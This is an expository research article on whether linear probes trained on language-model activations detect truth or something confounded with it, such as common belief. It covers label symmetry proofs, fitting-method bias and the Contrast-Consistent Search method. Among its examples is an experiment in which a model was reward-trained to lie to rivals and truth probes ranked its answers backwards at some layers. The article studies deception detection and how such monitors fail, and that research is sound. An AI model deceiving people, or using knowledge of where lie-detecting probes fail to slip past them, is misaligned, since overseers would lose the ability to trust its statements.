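# Probing a neural network for concepts that coincide throughout the training data

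## Probes, concepts and what it means for two concepts to be confounded

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal numbers of a neural network to detect a concept, such as whether the sentence the network is processing is true. The network is usually a large language model, trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Such models sometimes produce falsehoods even when they seem to hold the correct information, so a probe that detected truth could serve as a lie detector. Researchers disagree about whether any existing probe does this, and part of the disagreement is about the examples used to train probes. Suppose people commonly believe every true sentence in those examples and reject every false one. Training a probe to detect truth is then the same procedure as training it to detect common belief, and gives the same result.

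### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes a token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, only the activation at "round" in "The earth is round" can depend on the whole sentence. Probes for truth therefore usually read the activation at the last word or the full stop.

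A linear probe turns an activation into a single score:

s(x) = θ · h(x) + β

Here h(x) is the activation that the network computes for the input x, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and β is an offset. A score above zero counts as "true". Training adjusts θ and β but does not change the network. In logistic regression, the most common method, the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps the score s to a number between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure adjusts θ and β to bring that number close to 1 for examples labelled true and close to 0 for the rest. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also used a method that needs no iterative fitting, in which θ is the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

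Researchers then score the probe on examples held out from training. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, or on the whole of a different dataset. The simplest measure is accuracy, but it depends on the cut-off, so many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost all the true statements below the false ones.

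*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a probe to separate true statements from false ones. The probe is one direction at the last token of layer 49 of the model Qwen3-32B. Its training data were four sets of 354 statements: cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and the negations of both. On 200 held-out statements, the direction reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. These scores leave little doubt that the probe separates true statements from false ones in such data, but they don't show which property of the statements it uses to do so.

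### Concepts as functions

A candidate concept, in what follows, is a rule that assigns a value to every input: 1 if the concept applies, 0 if it does not. Truth is one such function, t. Common belief is another, b. The training distribution D is the range of inputs from which the probe's examples come. Two candidate concepts are perfectly confounded on D when

t(x) = b(x) for every x in D.

A disagreement case is an input on which the two functions take different values. If t and b are perfectly confounded, every disagreement case lies outside D. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls two labels "perfectly aliased" when they agree on all the fitting data, and gives a very clean example. A model learns a secret bit, which it should report correctly to an ally and flipped to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always equal on ally trials, and every rival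 trial is a disagreement case.

Whether two concepts are perfectly confounded depends on the distribution, and a sample can be misleading about this. If one input in a thousand in D is a disagreement case, a random sample of 354 will contain none about 70% of the time (0.999^354 ≈ 0.70). The probe's training data would then include no input on which the concepts differ, even though they do differ on D.

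Coinciding throughout the training data is also a much stronger condition than correlation. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, compared whether a model's answer was correct with whether the model endorsed that answer when asked about it afterwards. The two usually agree, but a model might give 197 as the product of 14 and 14 and then stand by it. By collecting many answers to each question, Lu obtained between 249 and 2,146 cases of disagreement for each combination of model and subject. Marks and Tegmark faced a similar confound between truth and the probability of the text. Among their Spanish translations, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to a sentence correlated at 0.95. Adding "not" to the sentences changed the correlation to −0.89, because the likely ending of such a sentence is now the false one. Researchers can break a confound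 of this kind if they can write and label cases where the two concepts disagree.

### Truth and common belief

Surveys of scientific knowledge include real statements for all four combinations of truth and common belief. The percentages below are the shares of Americans who answered correctly in 1988, from a series published by NCSES, the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation.

| | Commonly believed | Not commonly believed |
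|---|---|---|
| **True** | The continents have been moving for millions of years (80% correct) | Electrons are smaller than atoms (43% correct) |
| **False** | Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (25% correct) | All radioactivity is man-made (65% correct) |

Truth and common belief agree on the continents and on radioactivity. Electrons and antibiotics are disagreement cases. (The antibiotics entry takes a small inference, because the 75% who did not answer correctly may include people who had no opinion.)

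"Common belief" is a function only once a population and a date are specified. By 2018, half of the Americans surveyed knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses, so the statement barely belonged in its cell anymore, though its truth had not changed. The statement about electrons drew 58% correct answers in Canada in 2013 and 22% in China in 2015, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018). *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses this dependence. Its statements cover all four combinations of truth today and belief in some past era. For Charles Darwin, one of the false but believed statements is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

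An ordinary true/false dataset has no examples in the two disagreement cells, which would hold false statements that people believe and true statements that they don't. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that were "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous", such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". This let them study how a model represents truth without also testing how much it knows. But when nobody disputes whether a statement is true or false, belief matches truth, so both cells are empty. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their work cannot separate truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The *Social Priors* probe has the same limitation, since its training sets are of the same kind.

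An opinion poll would still find some disagreement cases in these data. Few Americans know that the Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe", so a majority might not affirm it. Common belief matches the labels on every row only if we count just the people who have a view on the matter. This version differs slightly from the one in the table and is harder to distinguish from truth, because it has no disagreement cases in these data.

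Filtering can also empty cells. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sampled five answers from a model to each question and discarded the questions on which its usual answer was wrong. This filter is sensible for the paper's aim of studying cases where the model demonstrably had the knowledge, but it leaves "true" and "what this model normally says" perfectly confounded on the remaining questions.

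### Why the list of rivals has no end

Common belief is only one rival among many. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe might have found instead of truth, any of which would have earned it an impressive score on the datasets they used. They come in a few shapes:

- True and something more: the sentence is true and contains no negation, is written in the style of Wikipedia, is easy to check online, is verifiable, is socially acceptable to assert, or is commonly believed.
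- True or something else: the sentence is true or appears in textbooks, is true or most Westerners believe it, is true or ambiguous.
- No mention of truth: the scientific community accepts the sentence, or some particular person believes it.

The first two shapes give ways to construct concepts that are confounded with truth. Take any property P that all the true statements in the training distribution share. "True and P" then equals truth on every training input, because it gives 0 to the false statements and 1 to the true ones. Similarly, if none of the false statements has a property Q, "true or Q" equals truth on every training input. There is no limit to the number of properties of either kind. For example, P could be being shorter than a hundred words, being in English, or having been written before next year. Counting also shows that many functions agree with truth on all of the training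 data. If m inputs lie outside the training distribution, there are 2^m ways to assign them 0 or 1, and each gives such a function.

Better data can rule out particular rivals. Including negated statements rules out "true and contains no negation", which was a real concern because most of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on unnegated statements did worse than chance on negated ones. But they argue that no refinement of the data will rule out every rival on the list, because at some point the labeller can no longer be sure of the labels.

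Most of the 2^m functions can be ignored, because they classify unfamiliar inputs so irregularly that no simple readout of a network's activations would reproduce them. The important alternatives are those that a network might plausibly compute to perform its task. Common belief is an obvious candidate, since information about what people commonly believe would help a model predict human writing.

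### What the labeller meant, what the probe computes, what the network encodes

The question "Is this a truth probe?" can be about the labeller, the probe or the network, and people arguing over probes often switch from one to another.

A probe receives the labels but not the concept the labeller had in mind. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe most directly learns to predict the label, which coincides with the truth only if the labels contain no mistakes. They found imperfect items in a dataset by the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, including the sentence that humans have five senses, which is commonly taught but not unambiguously true. A few such items are enough to make the labels fit common belief slightly better than they fit the truth.

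Given θ, β and the network, the probe assigns a definite score to every input, including the statements about electrons and antibiotics. The training data don't determine which candidate concept, if any, those scores match on other inputs. The scores could match truth on antibiotics and popular opinion on electrons, or they could follow some third property. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track the coherence of a statement, or how likely it is to appear in text.

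Labels alone do not show what the network encodes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that labels follow human knowledge, which may not match what the model has learned. Anyone with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may not represent the statement as either true or false. A probe can also learn the labelling task itself without revealing what the representation encodes, as *Not One Belief* (2026) warns, repeating earlier work. Having two names for a label also does not show that the network has two directions for them. Jayabahu notes that equal labels do not determine what the score means or how many distinct directions exist.

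"Encodes" is ambiguous. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong about the property. A probe's accuracy helps show whether the pattern carries the information, but hardly helps show whether the network uses it.

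These distinctions show how two researchers who seem to disagree can both be right. One says that a probe detects truth, meaning that it labels new statements correctly. The other replies that the model has only absorbed what people write. The first is describing the probe on familiar kinds of input and the second is making a claim about the network, but neither has said what happens on a disagreement case. Some studies don't need to settle the question. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how the scores of such probes respond to preceding sentences. They concede that a model's "beliefs" are hard to tell apart from commonly held ones, and consider their results valuable whoever the beliefs belong to. That seems fair for a study of context, but a lie detector would have to tell the two apart.

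### Where the confound lies

Two concepts can be confounded only in the probe's dataset. For example, truth and common belief coincide across the cities and translations, but they differ on many other statements, and the network may well treat the two concepts differently. The remedy is then to add correctly labeled statements like those about electrons and antibiotics.

The confounding can also lie in the network's own training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that, because models learn by imitating human text, truth probes are likely to capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact. The first is a definition and the second a conjecture, so neither is a measured result. If they are right, a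 better dataset for the probe may not be enough, because a network that never needed to distinguish truth from majority assertion may have no separate representation of truth for the probe to find. However, the confounding in real training text is surely imperfect. Many pages explain that antibiotics do not kill viruses, and what most people believe is not always what most texts assert.

The confounds that are hardest to remove hold for every input that people can label. "True" and "true and verifiable" are confounded in this way, because a careful labeller has to verify a statement before labelling it. Levinstein and Herrmann give examples that labellers would have to leave out, including whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment and whether Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition. If some of these questions have true answers that nobody can establish, those answers are disagreement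 cases between the two concepts, and no labelled dataset will contain them. Common belief is easier to separate from truth, because a pharmacologist could have marked the antibiotics statement false in 1988 whatever the public thought.

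## Why matching labels cannot decide, and what decides instead

If truth and common belief take the same value on every training example, the labels fit both, and nothing in the data shows which one the researcher meant. Training still produces one probe, which gives some answer on claims where the two differ, such as those about electrons and antibiotics. That answer depends on how the network represents the two concepts and on details of the fitting method unrelated to either.

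### Proof that the labels cannot decide

Let x₁, …, xₙ be training inputs from a distribution D on which t and b are perfectly confounded. A researcher who wants a truth probe gives each input the label t(xᵢ), and one who wants a belief probe gives it b(xᵢ). Training searches for a probe s with a small total loss, where ℓ measures how badly a score fits a label:

L_t(s) = ℓ(s(x₁), t(x₁)) + … + ℓ(s(xₙ), t(xₙ))

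Since t(xᵢ) = b(xᵢ) for every i, replacing t with b changes no term of this sum. So L_t(s) = L_b(s) for every probe s and every choice of ℓ. The two losses have the same minima and gradients, and training takes the same steps on both.

The argument also covers methods that don't minimise a loss. If a procedure's only inputs are the examples, their labels, the network and a random seed, both researchers supply identical inputs and so get identical probes. If the procedure also guesses which concept the researcher meant, and guesses truth with probability p, it is right with probability p when the researcher meant truth and 1 − p when the researcher meant belief. The average of these is ½ for any p.

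A procedure can succeed more than half the time only by favoring one concept in advance. If a fraction π of researchers mean truth and the procedure picks truth with probability p, its success rate is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). The highest possible rate is the larger of π and 1 − π, achieved by ignoring the data and always guessing the more common intention. The data are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

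On a disagreement case, a probe that outputs 0 or 1 must match exactly one of t and b, so its accuracies as a truth probe and as a belief probe over these cases add up to 1. Jayabahu derives the same identity for AUROC in the game where a model reports a secret bit honestly to an ally and flipped to a rival. For a probe fitted on ally trials, the AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer sum to 1 on rival trials. Across 751 combinations of experiment and layer, the sum differed from 1 by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

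Fitting a probe to the labels may still give a unique solution, but the labels don't determine which concept that solution represents. The proof no longer applies once the data include an example on which the two concepts differ. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that we cannot expect any model to separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples on which they differ can be enough.

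### More data, better scores and larger probes

Collecting more examples from D adds terms to the loss, but these terms are also the same for t and b. More data can help distinguish truth from a rival that differs from it on rare inputs in D, but not from a perfectly confounded one.

Held-out accuracy has the same limitation when the held-out examples come from D, because it compares the probe's outputs with labels that fit both concepts. In Jayabahu, two probes for the secret bit, fitted under differently worded prompts, both classified held-out ally trials with accuracy 1.000. On the same set of rival trials, their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986. Calibration on D cannot separate the concepts either. If 90% of the statements in D that a probe scores at 0.9 are true, then 90% are also commonly believed.

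A larger probe can only make the problem worse. If it can compute everything the smaller probe could, every solution that fitted the data before is still available, along with new ones. Even for linear probes, the data often leave more than one solution. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "horse" and "building", on a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. The layer has far more dimensions than the 100 images, and logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts.

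In the same paper, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from features that merely accompany the concept. For example, they trained a normal probe for horses and collected 50 images without horses that it had wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without horses, so its training data contained no horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, such probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, against 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had a cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this overlap results from the design, because the second probe was trained on the first probe's mistakes. Even so, the 74% is hard to reconcile with the idea that high accuracy shows a probe has found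 its concept.

Correlations in the dataset can also make a concept look important to a network that never learned to use it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without one artifact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then audited it on test sets with the artifact pasted into a growing share of the melanoma images. As the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artifact's importance score from a linear probe also rose, reaching as much as 12% of the total over 18 concepts.

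### What control tasks test

A well-known safeguard, the control task, tests whether a probe has learned a task by itself, with little help from the structure of the activations. Accuracy alone does not show this, but a control task still cannot separate confounded concepts. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. In the control task they built for comparison, every word in the vocabulary receives one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

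Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech may therefore come only from its greater capacity to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%.

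Later papers have questioned how well the control isolates the probe's contribution. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best model for a control task simply memorises the tag for each word and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, so the task may have little in common with natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

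Neither objection matters much for confounded concepts, because selectivity is the same for both concepts. The first term is equal for t and b because their labels are equal, and the second term involves neither concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. This is too strong when another concept fits the same labels. A selective probe trained on cities and translations gives us reason to think that the activations carry information that distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, but that information could be about either concept.

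### A linear example

A network with just two coordinates is enough to show what fills the gap. Let t and b now take the values 1 and −1, and let the activation be

h = (a·t, c·b)

The positive numbers a and c set how strongly the network represents truth and common belief. In training, t and b are always equal, so every activation is either (a, c) or (−a, −c). A probe with direction θ = (θ₁, θ₂) and no offset gives true statements the score aθ₁ + cθ₂ and false ones the negative of that score. Every θ with aθ₁ + cθ₂ = 1 therefore reproduces the labels exactly. These directions form a line that contains a pure truth probe (1/a, 0), a pure belief probe (0, 1/c) and every blend of the two.

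A common way of choosing among them is to take the shortest θ, known as the minimum-norm solution. The shortest vector that reaches a line meets it at a right angle, and here it points along (a, c):

θ = (a, c) / (a² + c²)

On a statement that is true but not commonly believed, t = 1 and b = −1, the score is

s = (a² − c²) / (a² + c²)

If a = c, the score is 0, exactly at the cut-off. If a = 1 and c = 3, the score is (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8, and the probe classifies the true statement as false because people do not believe it. The quantities are squared because a more strongly represented concept has a larger signal in the activation and also gets more weight in the minimum-norm solution.

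Researchers rarely ask for the minimum norm explicitly, but ordinary training leads to the same direction. Every step of gradient descent changes θ by a multiple of (a, c), so a probe that starts at zero never leaves that direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) covers the general case. Gradient descent on a squared loss from the origin reaches the minimum-norm solution. For logistic regression with separable classes, the paper proves that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. In the two-coordinate example, the minimum-norm and maximum-margin directions are the same.

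The starting point can matter too. If θ does not start at zero, the part of it perpendicular to (a, c) never changes, because the gradient has no component in that direction. Under a squared loss, that part stays in the finished probe. It also stays under a logistic loss, but the rest of θ grows, so it slowly becomes a smaller share of the whole. Soudry and colleagues show that the error in θ's direction typically shrinks like 1/log(number of steps).

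The difference-in-means probe gives the same direction without any training steps. The average activation is (a, c) for the true statements and (−a, −c) for the false ones, so the difference is (2a, 2c). Marks and Tegmark recommend this method partly because logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction when another feature varies in the data. Taking the difference averages out a feature that varies independently of truth, but not one that is perfectly confounded with it, because that feature also differs between the two classes.

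An L1 penalty, which minimises |θ₁| + |θ₂|, instead puts all the weight on the larger feature. To score 1 on the training data, the probe needs a weight of 1/a if it uses only truth and 1/c if it uses only belief, so the larger feature needs less weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides the gradient in each coordinate by a running estimate of its size. The two gradients here are always in the ratio a to c, so this division makes them essentially equal, and a probe that starts at zero ends up with equal weights.

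The table compares these probes for a = 1 and c = 3, with each probe rescaled to score 1 when both concepts apply.

| Fitting method | θ | Score if true and believed | Score if true but not believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm, or gradient descent from zero | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Difference in means | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Adam from zero | (0.25, 0.25) | 1 | −0.5 |
| L1 penalty | (0, 0.33) | 1 | −1 |
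| Pure truth probe | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

All five probes are perfect on the training distribution. The first four follow belief to different degrees, and with a = 3 and c = 1 they would follow truth instead. The results for Adam and L1 also depend on each concept having its own coordinate, which is unlikely in a large network.

When the activations are noisy, two methods fitted to the same network, examples and labels can give opposite answers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the truth coordinate and 1 in the belief coordinate. The difference-in-means probe still follows belief on more than 99% of disagreement cases. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark also use a corrected version, which multiplies the direction by the inverse of the covariance within each class. This divides each weight by the variance of the noise, so the score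 on a true but disbelieved statement becomes proportional to a²/0.2² − c²/1² = 25 − 9. The corrected probe therefore follows truth on more than 99% of disagreement cases.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a penalty amounts to a Bayesian prior on the weights, with L1 corresponding to a Laplace distribution and L2, which penalises the squared length, to a normal distribution. This is the prior preference that the proof calls for, but it is about weights rather than concepts, so it favours whichever concept the probe can read with smaller weights. A researcher who sets the penalty has probably not considered whether that concept would be truth.

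### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. In the linear example, it consists of the relative sizes of a and c, the penalty, the optimiser and the starting point. Much of what researchers know about inductive bias comes from work on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to accompany the intended one. For instance, image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture, while people rely on shape. Such a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

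In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features that each predicted the label 90% of the time, then amplified one to make it more available. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied more on the amplified feature, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive than the other. The effect grew with network depth. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, the classifier also relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels.

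Linear models showed almost no such bias, unlike in the example with a = 1 and c = 3, because the training data were different. Hermann and colleagues used two features that each had a 10% error rate and often disagreed, so the training data contained information about how much weight to give each. A linear model can then undo an amplification by shrinking the corresponding weight. Under perfect confounding, the data contain no such information, and the amplification directly affects the probe's answers. Their result for linear models therefore does not apply to linear probes trained on confounded concepts.

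The values of a and c in a trained network may depend on how hard each feature is to compute, among other things. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a string of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the activations at the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained around 5%. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features that were more common in the data, or that a transformer had to output earlier, also explained more variance.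 The pattern held across many architectures and optimisers, but some combinations weakened or reversed it.

The variance that a feature explains is proportional to the square of its strength, so these variances can go directly into the formula. If a probe's dataset confounded these two features and their directions were perpendicular, the difference-in-means probe would score a disagreement case at about (5 − 50)/(5 + 50) ≈ −0.8 for the hard feature. It would follow the easy feature even though the network computes both flawlessly. Nobody seems to have run this test, but the calculation shows that the feature a probe follows may be weak evidence of what the network computes.

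The choice of layer can also reverse the result. Jayabahu used reward training to teach Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals, and fitted probes for the secret bit on ally trials only. These probes ranked the rival trials perfectly by the true bit at some earlier layers, but almost perfectly backwards at the final layer, with an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. This may be because the final layers mostly represent the answer the model is about to give, so the prescribed answer becomes the larger feature there. In two other models, which learned from reward training to give rivals a constant answer, the final-layer AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969.

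Recent theory supports the idea that these preferences depend on the training set-up. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares optimisers on two-layer networks and finds that gradient descent learns a linear boundary, while Adam learns more varied features and a better, nonlinear boundary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts and found that it rose with their correlation with the correct label. Availability on this measure therefore depends partly on the dataset, and perfect confounding is the extreme case of this correlation.

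### Ambiguous training sets and the effect of pretraining

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct early test of what a language model does with an ambiguous dataset. It tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every negative sentence had neither property. The test sentences were disagreement cases, such as "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children", which has the verb form but not the word "the".

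Unlike probing, the experiment fine-tuned the model, so training on the task changed the whole network. Warstadt and colleagues scored the result by the correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic feature on the disagreement cases. A score of 1 meant that the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 meant that it always followed the surface feature. They pretrained 12 models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

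Control runs on unambiguous data first tested whether each model could learn each feature. Most could, including many with little pretraining. But on the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer clearly favored the surface features. Only the public RoBERTa used the linguistic feature with some regularity, and even it often used the surface one. Models needed far less pretraining to represent the linguistic features than to prefer them to the surface features.

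The models also relied on some features more than others. Most did not use sentence length, even when it matched the labels perfectly, but relied heavily on whether the sentence was in title case. This ranking would have been hard to guess in advance.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with disagreement cases labelled by the linguistic feature. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. On a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 disagreement cases in 10,000 examples. A few such cases can therefore be enough in practice as well as in theory, but the number needed depends on how strongly the model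 is biased toward the other feature.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of this process mathematically in a type of linear network. Fine-tuning may reuse the features from pretraining, refine them, or learn new ones regardless of them, depending on the scale of the initial weights and how that scale differs between layers. Probing leaves the network fixed, so a probe can only reuse existing features. The sizes of these features therefore probably matter even more for probing than for fine-tuning.

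### Is truth the favoured solution?

Some of this evidence is encouraging for truth probes. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiment, more pretraining led to deeper generalisations, and current language models are trained on far more than 30 billion words. Marks and Tegmark found a similar trend with model size. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated in the opposite direction. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both separated in the same direction. They interpret this to mean that small models represent surface features and larger ones represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

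They also found that, at least for simple datasets, true and false statements differed visibly along the two directions in which the activations varied most. So whatever separates the statements is a large feature, and probes pick up large features. One might also hope that truth is simpler to compute than a model of what people believe.

But most of this evidence compares truth with surface features, and common belief is not a surface feature. People hold common beliefs about cities as well as numbers, and adding "not" to a sentence reverses whether it is commonly believed, just as it reverses whether it is true. A network that represented only common belief could show the same alignment between "larger" and "smaller" statements as it grew. The large feature that Marks and Tegmark observed could also be common belief, since nobody disputes the statements they used.

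Lampinen and colleagues' results may even favour common belief over truth. A language model could plausibly learn what people usually say about a subject before it learns which of those statements are wrong, because the usual statements appear more often. Common belief would then be the more frequent feature and the one learned earlier, and both properties tended to increase a feature's share of the variance. This is speculation about pretraining, but the hope that truth is simpler is no better supported.

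Jayabahu's experiments are a further reason for caution, because the favoured solution was hard to predict even in a very simple game. Neither a model's rate of deception nor its confidence in its answers predicted how its probe scored the rival trials.

There seem to be reasonably good reasons to expect a probe on a large model to find something deeper than wording or sentence length, but the reasons to expect it to find truth rather than common belief are weak. Inspecting the training activations more closely would not strengthen them. In the linear example, every training activation is (a, c) or (−a, −c), and a researcher who sees only these two points cannot tell which part of the vector represents truth. To estimate a and c separately, the researcher needs inputs on which t and b differ.

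## Whether logical consistency can pick out truth without labels

When truth and common belief coincide throughout the training data, labels cannot separate them, so some researchers have tried using logical consistency instead. A clear-cut statement and its negation cannot both be true. A method could therefore look for truth by searching a network's activations for something that behaves this way. Because the training statements would not need labels, they could include claims whose truth nobody knows.

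*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The researchers hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would be logically consistent in this way, so that a feature that passed a test of consistency would probably be truth.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

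CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). CCS runs the network on both texts and records an activation for each, usually at the last token.

One text is true and the other false, but they also differ in ending with "Yes" or "No". To remove this second difference, CCS subtracts from each activation the average of its group, a step called normalisation:

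h̃(x⁺) = h(x⁺) − μ⁺ and h̃(x⁻) = h(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ that of all the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(x) = σ(θ · h̃(x) + β), where σ is the function used in logistic regression. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

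The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe trained on it alone could give every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss discourages this because it is 0.25 for such a pair, compared with 0.01 for a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1. Both losses are needed, because a probe could minimise the confidence loss alone by giving every text a probability of 0.

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But training doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", because a probe that scores a pair 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as the reversed probe, which scores it 0.1 and 0.9. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so no probe's accuracy could fall below 50%.

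They also point out that conjunctions could in principle settle the sign without labels. One could join a high-scoring statement to a low-scoring one with "and". Whichever end of the scale means "true", one of the two statements is false, so the conjunction is false and its score shows which end means "false". This would work equally well for a probe that tracks common belief, since people who reject half of a conjunction should reject the whole.

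Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS does not simply reproduce a model's output. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers.

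### Why any set of answers passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth at all. Their first theorem takes any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be truth, common belief or whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then:

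consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to each question is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q). So for every way of answering the questions, some probe gives those answers with zero loss.

The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. It uses a symmetrical version of the confidence loss, which also counts a probability close to 1 as confident. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the one wanted, replacing both of its probabilities p with 1 − p changes the answer but leaves the loss on that pair the same. With N training questions, any probe can therefore be changed to give any of the 2^N sets of answers without changing its loss.

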